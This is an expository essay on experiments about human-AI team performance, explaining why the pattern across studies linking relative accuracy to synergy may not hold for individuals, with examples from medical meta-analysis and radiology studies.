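In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), participants decided whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled, with advice from one of three simulated algorithms. The algorithms had similar accuracy but differed in how often they wrongly reported a stalled vessel and how often they missed one. Team performance depended both on how good the participants were compared with the AI and on whether the AI's errors complemented theirs. Relative accuracy therefore matters even when the task stays the same. However, the comparison between strong and weak participants was not randomised, because it relied on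 the skill they already had.

### Holding accuracy at 66% and changing the AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, kept the AI's accuracy fixed and varied how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, a property they call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

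The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. After each of the 100 animations they learned the correct answer. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of five simulated AIs, with 21 to 23 people per AI. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and one was right 55% of the time.

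They also derived how well an ideal user would do. If the person is equally accurate on every question, they should use the AI's answer whenever its confidence is high enough to make it more likely to be right than they are. The team's score is then

T = H × [A·Φ(k) + (1 − A)·Φ(k + u)] + A × [1 − Φ(k)]

where u is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard-deviation units, and k = (logit H − logit A)/u − u/2. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The first part covers the questions on which the AI's confidence is low and the person keeps their own answer. The second covers the questions on which the AI is confident and right.

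The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for each group's accuracy before advice. Synergy is the difference between the group averages, in percentage points.

| AI alone | AUC | People's first answers | Team | Synergy | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | +1 | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | +3 | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | +7 | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | +12 | 82% |
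| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | +21 | 78% |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, synergy rose from about zero to 12 points as their confidence became more informative. Li and Steyvers confirmed this with a regression across participants, in which each 0.1 increase in AUC added about 2 points of synergy. The AI was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the humans in all four groups, but no group's team performance was worse than the AI alone. The pooled average for experiments where the AI leads would suggest the opposite. The results also go against the closeness hypothesis, since the group with the largest synergy was no closer to the AI in accuracy than the others.

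Of the five AIs, only the 55% one was less accurate than the people, and its team achieved the largest synergy, which agrees with the pooled pattern. But that team scored 78%, the same as the team with the 66% AI of equal sensitivity, so the additional 9 points of synergy come entirely from the lower benchmark. The team with the 55% AI also did significantly better than the teams with the other three 66% AIs. A less accurate AI that signals its mistakes can therefore lead to better final decisions than a more accurate one that doesn't.

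This tradeoff disappears when the person is only guessing. Li and Steyvers show that the best policy is then always to follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

These results may also help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing people the AI's confidence. Their variable records whether participants saw a confidence score, not how informative it was. All five groups here saw one, and its benefit ranged from zero to 12 points of synergy.

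An AUC of 0.99 is probably not typical of real systems. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of language models on a reading-comprehension test and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. An experiment that replaces a real model with a more accurate one will therefore often improve the confidence signal as well.

The participants also received feedback after every answer, which is rare in the pooled experiments. All five groups received it, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have raised the overall level of synergy by letting people learn over 100 questions how far to trust the AI's confidence.

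### Different results at the same accuracy gap

The next table puts the conditions with reported scores side by side, ordered by relative accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Condition | Relative accuracy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | about +17 | no detectable gain |
| Birds, with notes on the AI's failures | +8 | +9 |
| Dots, 55% AI with informative confidence | +2 | +21 |
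| Recruiters, 75% AI | −3 | 0 |
| Dots, 66% AI with uninformative confidence | −9 | +1 |
| Dots, 66% AI with informative confidence | −13 | +12 |
| Recruiters, 85% AI | −13 | −11 |
| Hotel reviews, with notes on the AI's failures | −18 | −4 |
| Recruiters, nearly perfect AI | about −27 | about −15 |

In two of the conditions, the AI was 13 points more accurate than the humans, but the team results differed widely. People judging dots had a nearly perfect signal of which recommendations were doubtful, and their team finished 12 points above the AI. Recruiters had no such information, and their team finished 11 points below it. The accuracy gap alone is therefore a weak guide to how a particular team will perform, as the large variation left within each group of the meta-analysis also suggests.

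The human-led rows match the pooled pattern: none shows a loss, and the gain is smaller when the human's lead is larger. But these three rows come from different tasks and interfaces, so they could differ for the same reasons as the studies in a meta-regression. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, and two experiments varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same. In the recruiter experiment, the team's score was 1 point lower when the AI's accuracy was raised from 75% to 85%. In the dots experiment, raising the AI's accuracy from 55% to 66% at the same AUC did not change the team's score, give or take about 5 points. Synergy fell by about 10 points in both cases because the benchmark rose and the team's score did not.

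This suggests that the benchmark also accounts for part of the pooled difference between experiments where humans were more accurate than the AI and those where the AI was more accurate, although it cannot explain the gains in the first group.

None of these experiments randomly assigned human accuracy while keeping the task and the AI the same. Researchers could do this with the dots task by shortening the animation for some participants or making the most common colour stand out more for others, without changing a simulated AI's accuracy. Combining several levels of human accuracy with several levels of AI accuracy would produce both a large human lead and a small AI lead, the two cases on which the competing explanations disagree.

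## Why a pattern across studies may not hold for individuals

Making the dots easier or harder to judge would change every participant's accuracy, but it would not show whether the more skilled people in a group use an AI better than the less skilled ones. The best-known explanation of the pooled pattern is roughly that they do, and the data behind the pattern cannot test it.

### The conjecture and its later use

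Vaccaro and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 for systems in which a person makes the final decision. They suggested that when people are better than the algorithm overall, they may also be better at deciding when to trust their own opinion and when to rely on the algorithm's. They called this "one potential explanation" and offered it as a hypothesis for the hotel-review and bird studies. They did not measure how well people decided when to trust the AI, because they had collected only the average scores in each condition and some features of each experiment.

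Malone gave a different version in an interview for MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. If a human alone is better, he said, "then the human is probably better than AI at knowing when to trust" either of them. He compares how well the person and the AI judge whose answer to use, while the paper compares people who are more accurate than the AI with people who are less accurate. A person could be better than the AI at judging whose answer to use and still do it poorly.

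*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) calls relative ability an even stronger moderator than task type, which fairly describes the F statistics in the 2024 analysis. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call it the decisive moderator. They warn that the pooled numbers vary widely and come mostly from older classifiers, but they also advise organisations to assign people to work where the moderator analysis indicates they add value, such as specification, exception handling and accountability. The 2024 analysis did not compare any of those activities.

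*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) attributes the loss on the hotel reviews to a failure of "trust calibration", meaning that people did not match their trust to the AI's reliability. That turns the conjecture into a finding. The evidence consists of three averages (55% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 69% for the team), and very different behaviour could produce them. Here are two invented versions:

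- 78 of every 100 participants copy the AI on every review, and the other 22 ignore it completely.
- All 100 participants follow the AI on 78% of the reviews where they disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong.

Both versions give a team score of 69%. In the first, nobody weighs individual reviews, and the 22 people who ignore the AI cause the whole loss. In the second, everybody loses a few points by overruling the AI at the wrong times. Persuading 22 people to use the AI would fix the loss in the first version but not in the second.

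### Studies, people and single cases

The pooled result and the conjecture are claims about different things, and each needs its own data.

| Claim about | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | Experiments in which people are on average more accurate than the AI tend to show a joint gain | Average scores from each experiment |
| People | In the same experiment, participants who are more accurate than the AI gain more from working with it | Each participant's scores with and without the AI |
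| Single cases | Participants who are more accurate than the AI choose better between its answer and their own | Each participant's answer to each question, before and after the advice |

The 2024 meta-regression supports only the claim about studies. The conjecture is about choices in single cases, and "the humans" in it could mean either particular people or an experiment's participants as a group. If it means the group, the conjecture is that people as a group are more selective on tasks where, as a group, they beat the AI. The comparison of birds and hotel reviews fits that reading because it compares two tasks. Even if the conjecture is true of groups, the best bird-watchers in the bird experiment may not have been the best at spotting the AI's mistakes.

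### Robinson's census data

A relation between group averages can differ from the relation among the individuals in those groups, and can even have the opposite sign. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gives the classic demonstration, using figures from the 1930 US census. Among individuals, the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118, so immigrants were slightly less likely to be able to read. Across state percentages, the correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy.

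Both figures are correct. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born people were more literate than elsewhere. Concluding from the state percentages alone that immigrants read better than other Americans would be an example of the ecological fallacy.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of studying individuals and ignoring their surroundings. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) call this the "individualistic" fallacy in *Revisiting Robinson*, which reanalysed the census data with a model that included both individuals and states. A pattern across states, or across experiments, may therefore reflect something real about the setting, such as how visible the AI's mistakes are in a particular task.

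### Aggregation bias in medical trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask which patients benefit most from a treatment. A meta-regression can relate each trial's average benefit to the average age of its patients, but *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* points out that this relation may not hold between an individual patient's benefit and age. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016) add in *One‐stage individual participant data meta‐analysis models* that such regressions have low power, so they often miss relations that exist.

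*Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the distortion can be, using ten trials of drugs for high blood pressure with records for 28,581 patients. One way to estimate whether the drugs work better for women than for men is to pool the results for each sex separately and subtract. This gives a reduction in blood pressure of 10.59 units in women and 9.02 in men, a difference of 1.57.

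The other approach compares women with men within each trial and averages the ten differences. This gives 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 2.07, so there may be no difference. The first approach gives a difference twice as large because the share of men varied from about 23% to 70% between trials. Trials with many women therefore count more towards the women's average, which also reflects everything else that was different about those trials.

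The same thing happened with age. Within the trials, each additional year of age was associated with an extra reduction of 0.036 units, with an interval (−0.19 to 0.12) that includes zero. When Riley and colleagues fitted a common but flawed model that also uses differences between trials, the estimated extra reduction was 0.079 units per year, with an interval that excludes zero. The flawed estimate also looked more precise, so a researcher who saw both might have preferred it.

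Riley and colleagues call this distortion aggregation bias. Their extreme example is a trial with only male patients, which provides no information about how men and women differ but still affects the men's average, and therefore the estimated difference between the sexes. The 2024 meta-regression is closer to this extreme than to the ten drug trials, because Vaccaro and colleagues assigned each comparison as a whole to the human-led or the AI-led group. The difference of 1.00 in synergy therefore includes no information about how participants in the same condition differ.

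### Separating the two slopes

If researchers have each person's results, they can estimate the two relations separately. Riley and colleagues do this by subtracting the study's average from each person's value, which statisticians call centring, and by including the study's average as a predictor of its own. Applied to human-AI experiments and simplified, the model is:

synergy = constant + B × (study's average relative accuracy) + W × (person's relative accuracy − study's average) + variation between studies + error

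B, the between-study slope, is how much synergy changes from one study to another as the average participant becomes more accurate relative to the AI. W, the within-study slope, is how much synergy differs between two people in the same study when one is a point more accurate than the other.

An invented example shows that the two slopes can have opposite signs. Two people take part in each of two studies, and "team" means a person's score when working with the AI.

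| | AI alone | Person alone | Relative accuracy | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, Ana | 60 | 65 | +5 | 73 | +8 |
| Study A, Ben | 60 | 85 | +25 | 87 | +2 |
| **Study A, average** | 60 | 75 | +15 | 80 | +5 |
| Study B, Cleo | 85 | 60 | −25 | 83 | −2 |
| Study B, Dan | 85 | 80 | −5 | 79 | −6 |
| **Study B, average** | 85 | 70 | −15 | 81 | −4 |

The study averages match the pooled pattern, with a gain of 5 points where people are more accurate than the AI and a loss of 4 where the AI is more accurate. Between the studies, synergy rises by 9 points as relative accuracy rises by 30, so the between-study slope, B, is +0.3. Within each study, however, the more accurate person has lower synergy. Ben is 20 points more accurate than Ana, but his synergy is 6 points lower. Dan is 20 points more accurate than Cleo, but his synergy is 4 points lower. The within-study slope, W, is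 therefore about −0.25.

A researcher who put all four people into one regression without centring would find a slope of +0.13. This is an average of the slope across studies, weighted 69%, and the slope across people within a study, weighted 31%, and it matches neither. It would suggest that a person who improves at the task should expect to gain more from the AI, which is wrong for everyone in the example.

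The example shows only that this pattern is consistent with the averages. We could just as easily invent participants who give the same averages but for whom W is positive.

Synergy is also an imperfect sign of how well someone judges when to trust the AI. Suppose each question in study A has two possible answers, and people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Ana's +8 and Ben's +2 could then arise if both accepted half of the AI's useful corrections, while Ana accepted 10% of its harmful ones and Ben only 7%. Ben would be the better judge but would gain less, because he is right 85% of the time and has few errors left to correct. Researchers testing the conjecture therefore have to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice, as well as how much they gain.

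### Why the slopes might differ

Within a study, everyone usually works with the same AI on the same kind of task, so relative accuracy varies only because some people are better at the task than others. Between studies, it also varies because the tasks, AI models and participants differ. A rise in relative accuracy from a participant's greater skill may therefore not affect team performance in the same way as an equal rise from switching to a task that suits people better.

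*Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis* describes aggregation bias as trial-level confounding, in which the between-study slope also reflects any other differences between trials that correlate with the average of the patient covariate. Human-AI experiments have many such differences, since those where people are more accurate than the AI also tend to differ in type of data and answer format. These features may account for part of the between-study slope, B, but they do not confound the within-study slope, W, because they are the same for everyone in a study.

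The two slopes sometimes agree. *Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis* reports simulations in which leaving out the centring barely changed the estimates. If no characteristic of the trials is related to both the patients' average and the size of the effect, the slopes agree and mixing them does no harm. Assuming this for human-AI experiments would be optimistic.

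### What an average score hides

Suppose people average 70% on a task, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the AI scores 75%. Vaccaro and colleagues would code this experiment as one where the AI is more accurate than humans. If the scores are normally distributed, about 31% of participants still beat the AI. In the bird task, people averaged 81% and the AI scored 73%. If we assume the same spread, about 21% of participants would have scored below the AI, even though people were more accurate on average.

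Many of these exceptions may be due to chance. The median experiment in the 2024 data had 30 trials per participant. Over 30 trials, the score of a person whose long-run accuracy is 70% has a standard error of about 8 points, so that person could easily score 62%, far below the AI's 75%, or 78%, above it. Berger and colleagues found that a quarter of the effect sizes come from experiments with 15 trials or fewer, where that person's standard error would be at least 12 points. Another quarter come from experiments with 100 trials or more, where it would be 5 points or less.

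The observed variance in participants' scores is 10², or 100, and luck on 30 questions contributes about 70 of it. The remaining 30 reflects real differences in ability, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. That means only 18% of the participants are truly more accurate than the AI, not the 31% who scored higher. Some of those 18% would score below the AI by bad luck, so about six in ten of the participants who outscored the AI would have done so by luck.

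A study can measure its participants' average accuracy much more precisely than any one participant's. With 50 participants, the standard error of the average is only about 1.4 points, so the study can establish quite reliably that the average participant is less accurate than the AI while leaving it unclear which individuals are.

### When the moderator and the outcome share an error

Luck in the human's unaided score also creates false patterns, because researchers use that score twice. They use it to calculate relative accuracy, and they subtract it from the team's score to calculate augmentation and, when the human is more accurate than the AI, synergy.

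Medical researchers made this mistake when they asked whether treatments help high-risk patients more. They commonly measured underlying risk by the share of a trial's control group who had, say, a heart attack, and compared it with the treatment's benefit in that trial. If an unusually large share of the control group has heart attacks by chance, the trial appears to have both high-risk patients and an effective treatment. Sharp, Thompson and Altman showed in 1996 that this analysis is seriously misleading because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be less extreme when measured again. The bias is worst when trials are small or when the true risk hardly varies between them. Plotting the treated group's event rate against the control group's does not usually remove it.

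In human-AI experiments, the unaided score plays the part of the control group's risk. Suppose every participant is truly right 70% of the time alone and 77% of the time with an AI that scores 75%. Everyone then has the same augmentation (+7) and the same synergy (+2), so relative accuracy cannot predict anything. Each participant answers 30 questions alone and a different set of questions with the AI. The averages would come out roughly like this:

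| | Unaided score above the AI's | Unaided score below the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 28% | 72% |
| Average unaided score | 80% | 66% |
| Average team score | 77% | 77% |
| Measured augmentation | −3 | +11 |
| Measured synergy | −3 | +2 |

The 28% of people who seem to beat the AI appear to lose 3 points by using it, and everyone else appears to gain. Neither difference is real, because the 28% had a lucky set of questions when they worked alone and their scores returned to normal afterwards.

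This error works against the conjecture because it makes people who are more accurate than the AI look worse at using it. A researcher who calculated W from such data could find a negative slope where none exists. A positive slope despite the error would be stronger evidence for the conjecture than it first appears.

Chance tends to lower measured synergy. Synergy is the team's score minus the better of the human's and the AI's measured scores, and the better of two noisy scores is on average at least as high as the truly better score. In the example, the average over all participants falls from +2 to about +0.6. The error in study averages has the same direction but is far smaller. Chance in the choice of baseline therefore cannot by itself create the gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found where humans outperform AI, and if anything it hides some of that gain.

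Error from the choice of images can contribute to the difference between human-led and AI-led experiments, through the AI's score. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some studies measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. Their model weights results by the variation between participants, so it does not account for the number of images. If everyone judges the same 15 images, recruiting more participants does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of images.

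Suppose people and the AI are both right 75% of the time in the long run, with unrelated mistakes, and people accept half of the useful corrections and a fifth of the harmful ones. The team scores 80.6%, a synergy of +5.6. On 15 images, the AI's score will typically be about 9 points too high or too low. For simplicity, assume that the images are otherwise typical:

- If the AI is lucky, it scores 84%. The team gains only about 2.5 points from this, because people accept only some of the additional correct answers. Synergy appears to be about −1.
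- If the AI is unlucky, it scores 66%. The team loses about 2.5 points, the person's 75% becomes the benchmark, and synergy appears to be about +3.

The experiment would show a 4-point difference in favour of human-led teams even though the true accuracies are equal. With 500 images, the difference shrinks to less than 1 point. Luck in the unaided human score shifts the result the other way, as in the example where each participant answers 30 questions alone, and the published averages are not enough to work out which error is larger. Both errors matter mainly when the human and the AI have similar accuracy, and neither can turn a true loss into the average gain of 0.39 to 0.46.

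### Pooling participants' records

Sharp, Thompson and Altman recommend replacing the control group's risk with characteristics that researchers measured at the start of each trial. The equivalent here is to test participants unaided first, then use different cases to measure how they work with the AI. A lucky score on the first set then has no effect on the second. If an experiment has only one set of unaided answers, researchers can split it at random, using one half to rank participants and the other to calculate synergy.

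Using separate cases removes the false pattern but not the noise in unaided scores. In the example with a spread of 10 points, only about 30% of the variance in those scores reflects ability, so a regression on them would give about 30% of the true slope. A true W of −0.25 would be estimated as about −0.08. With 100 unaided questions instead of 30, the share rises to about 59%. Noise barely affects the between-study slope, because study averages are much more accurate than individual scores. Researchers could therefore find a steep B and a shallow W even if the true slopes were the same, unless they correct for the noise.

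Experiments that use separate groups for the human-alone and team conditions measure only one of the two scores needed for each participant. A sequential design, in which people answer, see the advice and then answer again, measures both. According to Berger and colleagues, 114 of the 370 effect sizes (31%) come from such designs. But the first and final answers concern the same cases, so luck in the first answers partly carries over to the final ones. With the rates of acceptance used above and an AI that is right 75% of the time, if luck raised someone's first score by 10 points, it would raise their final score by about 6, and their augmentation would look about 4 points too low.

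Few single experiments have enough participants to estimate W precisely, which is the main reason for pooling participant-level data. Riley and colleagues say that a trial typically needs at least four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between patients as to detect the overall effect. They describe two ways to pool the data, which usually give nearly the same answer. Researchers can fit one model with centring to all the records at once, or they can work in two stages, estimating the slope inside each study and then averaging the slopes as in an ordinary meta-analysis. The two-stage method also allows a team that cannot share its records to contribute its slope and standard error.

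Some of their other recommendations matter here as well:

- **Keep relative accuracy as a number.** Dividing people at the AI's score would treat someone 1 point ahead like someone 20 points ahead. In a set of trials on weight gain in pregnancy, dividing women into two groups by body mass index wasted as much information as discarding about a third of the records.
- **Allow for curves.** In the blood-pressure trials, a straight line showed no relation between age and benefit. A curve showed that a 55-year-old's blood pressure fell by about 3 units more than a 40-year-old's, and that the benefit seemed to shrink again in very old patients. Since theory suggests that synergy peaks where the human and the AI are about equally accurate, a straight line through people on both sides of the peak could be flat even if the relation were strong.

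Even a well-estimated W would not show that skill causes better use of the AI. *Use of multiple covariates in assessing treatment-effect modifiers* gives the example of a cancer treatment that works only once the disease has spread. If older patients are more likely to have advanced disease, the treatment will appear to work better in older patients. Similarly, accurate participants may be more motivated or spend more time on each question, and either could make them more selective in using the AI, regardless of their skill. Researchers can include these features in the statistical model if they recorded them.

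Berger and colleagues still describe a participant-level meta-analysis as their overall goal, but they could not do one with the data that Vaccaro and colleagues assembled, which contain only averages over all the trials in a condition. Some of the original studies have public data, but fewer have enough to reconstruct the order in which participants answered. Berger and colleagues conclude that the analysis needs a new systematic review that includes only studies with open data and clear trial sequences.

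The pooled slope from such a review would describe only studies with complete published data, and researchers who publish such data may differ from those who don't, for example by running larger experiments online with simple tasks. The automated update by Vaccaro and colleagues does not solve the problem either, because its agents extract only group-level figures from papers. Even its 1,955 effect sizes do not show which participants within a condition gain more from the AI. The same system could perhaps search for published data files, which would make the first step of the new review much easier.

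Having participant-level records is not enough if researchers analyse them badly. The paper that recasts aggregation bias as confounding notes that many participant-level meta-analyses still fail to separate information within studies from information between studies.

### What a regression across studies can support

A regression across studies can describe past experiments and help forecast similar ones. Before a new experiment, a researcher could test people and the AI separately and use the results to guess roughly whether a joint gain is likely. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals, which show how much true effects vary between studies. The intervals calculated from the averages and variances in the separate models for each group are about −1.0 to 1.8 where the human outperforms the AI and about −2.7 to 1.7 where the AI outperforms the human. Almost all of the first interval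 lies within the second, although the averages are nearly one standard deviation apart.

Meta-regression can also address features that are the same for everyone in a study. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes it as reasonable for trial features such as drug dose, whether or not researchers have patients' records. The AI's accuracy is usually this kind of feature. Average human accuracy is more like patients' average age, because accuracy varies among the people in a study. Relative accuracy is the difference between the two, so a regression on it combines a question that study averages can address with one they often can't. Entering the two accuracies separately would at least show which is associated with team performance, although both associations could still be confounded.

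Averages are useful for decisions about groups. A hospital choosing whether to give the same AI to all its radiologists needs to know how it will affect their average performance, and experiments on similar staff and tasks are useful evidence for that. The advice from Margondai and colleagues not to insert people into a stronger system's workflow as a formality applies to this kind of decision. But a hospital deciding which radiologists should have the authority to overrule the AI needs to know how each of them performs with it. In the invented study B, the average favors letting the AI work alone, but it doesn't show that Cleo works better with the AI than Dan does, despite being much less accurate without help.

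In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the few experiments that measured the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest, so even the pattern across studies may not hold for most of the literature.

Even reliable data on a person's overall accuracy cannot show whether they are right on a particular question. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time alone works with an AI that is right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If they disagree on 30 of every 100 questions, the person is right on 20 of those and the AI on 10. The person therefore has good reason to keep their own answer when they know nothing else about the question, but if they always do so, they gain nothing from the AI. To do better, they have to recognise some of the 10 questions on which the AI is right, and they cannot do that from overall accuracy alone.

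## What data on individual participants show

Several experiments measure each participant's accuracy alone and with an AI. Few also record how participants respond when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, so most of the evidence on selective reliance is indirect.

### Radiologists and a stronger AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists gave the probability that each condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

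The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on AUC, the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher rating than one without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85. Statistically combining its ratings with the radiologists' unaided ratings raised this to 0.88, so the radiologists' ratings contained information that the AI's did not. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Augmentation was therefore about zero, and synergy was presumably negative for most of the radiologists.

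Gains on some cases and losses on others cancel out in the average. The AI's prediction helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. Seeing the prediction also helped on cases where the radiologists had been unsure on their own, and hurt on cases where they had been confident that nothing was there. This last pattern may partly be regression to the mean, because the same unaided answers sort the cases and probably serve as the baseline. The pattern by the AI's confidence doesn't have this problem, because the AI's prediction for a case is the same in every experimental condition.

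Someone who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse, on average, for having more information. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

log odds with the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For a person who combines the sources correctly, b and d both equal 1, and the strength of the AI's evidence is adjusted for what the person has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was smaller than d). They also treated the two as independent, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

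An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would triple the odds. But the prediction is partly based on the same shadow, so it should raise the odds by only half, to 27%. If the radiologist counts the shadow twice, the estimate rises to 43%, which may lead to an unnecessary follow-up. If the radiologist also gives the AI's evidence half its weight (b = 0.5), the estimate is 30%, so underweighting the AI partly makes up for the double counting.

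Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make decisions worse but underweighting alone cannot, because a person who underweights the AI's prediction still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. They conclude from the radiologists' behavior that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees its prediction.

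This evidence is about radiologists as a group, most of whom were less accurate than the AI. They used the AI poorly, as the conjecture predicts, but the model does not show whether the better radiologists made smaller mistakes.

### Skill and gains among the radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for individual differences in the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Of the 140 radiologists whose records they used, 107 read 30 cases without the AI and 30 different cases with it, while 33 read the same 60 cases both ways, with two weeks between sessions. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured the gain from the AI, a form of augmentation, as the reduction in that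 error.

AI assistance helped some radiologists and hurt others. After a correction for chance, the half who benefited most reduced their error by 0.47 points on average, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36. These effects are small compared with unaided errors of 6 to 14 points, partly because many of the 15 conditions are rare and radiologists rule them out easily with or without help. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, individual effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6. Neither years of experience, nor a specialty in chest imaging, nor experience with AI tools predicted who gained.

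Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain from AI assistance either. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided error on one set of cases and the gain on others, because using the same noisy score for both creates a false pattern. They also repeated the analysis using the same cases for both to see how much difference this made. The table gives the average gain in five bands of unaided error.

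| Unaided error | Gain, measured on other cases | Gain, measured on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (most accurate) | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| Second band | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| Middle band | +0.59 | +0.66 |
| Fourth band | +0.30 | +0.98 |
| Highest (least accurate) | −0.42 | +0.41 |

In the last column, the AI seems to help weaker radiologists and harm the strongest. The slope is 0.36 points of gain for each point of unaided error (p < 0.001). When unaided error and gain were measured on separate cases, the slope was still positive but could easily be due to chance. It was significant for three of the 15 conditions when each was tested alone, but for none after correction for multiple testing.

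The absence of a clear slope does not rule out the conjecture. Suppose all radiologists moved the same fraction of the way from their own probability to the AI's. Those with larger errors would then gain more, and the slope would roughly equal that fraction, or exactly equal it if each condition is either present or absent. Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 18% suggests a slope of about 0.18. If the true slope were zero, the more accurate radiologists would be gaining more from the AI than they would under this uniform behaviour, which would be mild evidence for the conjecture. But the estimates are probably too uncertain to distinguish a slope of 0.18 from zero. The interval for the least accurate band, for instance, runs from −2.2 to 1.1.

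Radiologists with lower unaided error also had lower error with the AI, which ranged from 8.0 points in the most accurate band to 14.9 in the least accurate.

Yu and colleagues also grouped the changes in radiologists' error by how wrong the AI was. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points. When it was off by more than 80, which happened in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8 points. Since a prediction can be at most 100 points from a radiologist's own answer, they must have moved at least 17% of the way towards these predictions. They moved about as far towards the AI in general, so they showed little sign of discounting its worst mistakes. Yu and colleagues caution that several things affect these figures, including the case itself, so we can't infer from them how radiologists think.

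### Ability and knowing one's own ability

Radiologists are expensive to recruit, and researchers can rarely test each one on enough cases to measure skill precisely. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) instead used a task that anyone can do. They showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy but did not learn whether their answers were right.

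Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's probability on half of the photographs and 239 to never see it. The second group's scores on those photographs show how people would have done without help. Nobody saw the AI's probability on the remaining photographs, so these gave a separate measure of each participant's ability and calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy.

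The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants knew that it was better than the average person and worse than the best. Its help raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Still, 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its answers. For most people, then, augmentation was positive but synergy was negative.

They also change in opposite directions as ability rises. The table uses Caplin and colleagues' regression to predict scores for participants of average ability and for those one standard deviation below and above average. Judging from the spread of human scores, the AI was probably right about 76% of the time, so the last column is approximate.

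| Ability | Alone | With the AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 62% | 70% | +8 | about −6 |
| Average | 66% | 72% | +6 | about −4 |
| Above average | 70% | 75% | +5 | about −1 |

The weakest participant gains the most but still ends up furthest below the AI. A researcher who measured only augmentation would conclude that weaker people benefit more, while one who measured only synergy would conclude that stronger people work better with the AI.

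Both conclusions could hold even if everyone followed the AI equally selectively. Suppose that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that everyone accepts 42% of its useful corrections and 28% of its harmful ones. The three participants would then gain 8.0, 6.4 and 4.9 points, very close to the regression's 7.8, 6.3 and 4.7. In this case, more able people gain less only because they have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and more right answers to lose. The data can therefore be explained without the conjecture, but this doesn't prove that selectivity is the same for everyone, since two freely chosen rates can match a handful of numbers.

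Among people of equal ability, one standard deviation more calibration added 1.4 points to the gain from AI, about a fifth of the average gain. Low-ability participants who knew their ability was low gained nearly 10 points, while high-ability participants with poor calibration gained only about 3. In the group that never saw the AI, calibration had no detectable relation to accuracy after controlling for ability, so it is probably not just another measure of ability. The effect of calibration grew when Caplin and colleagues corrected for noise in the measures of ability and calibration.

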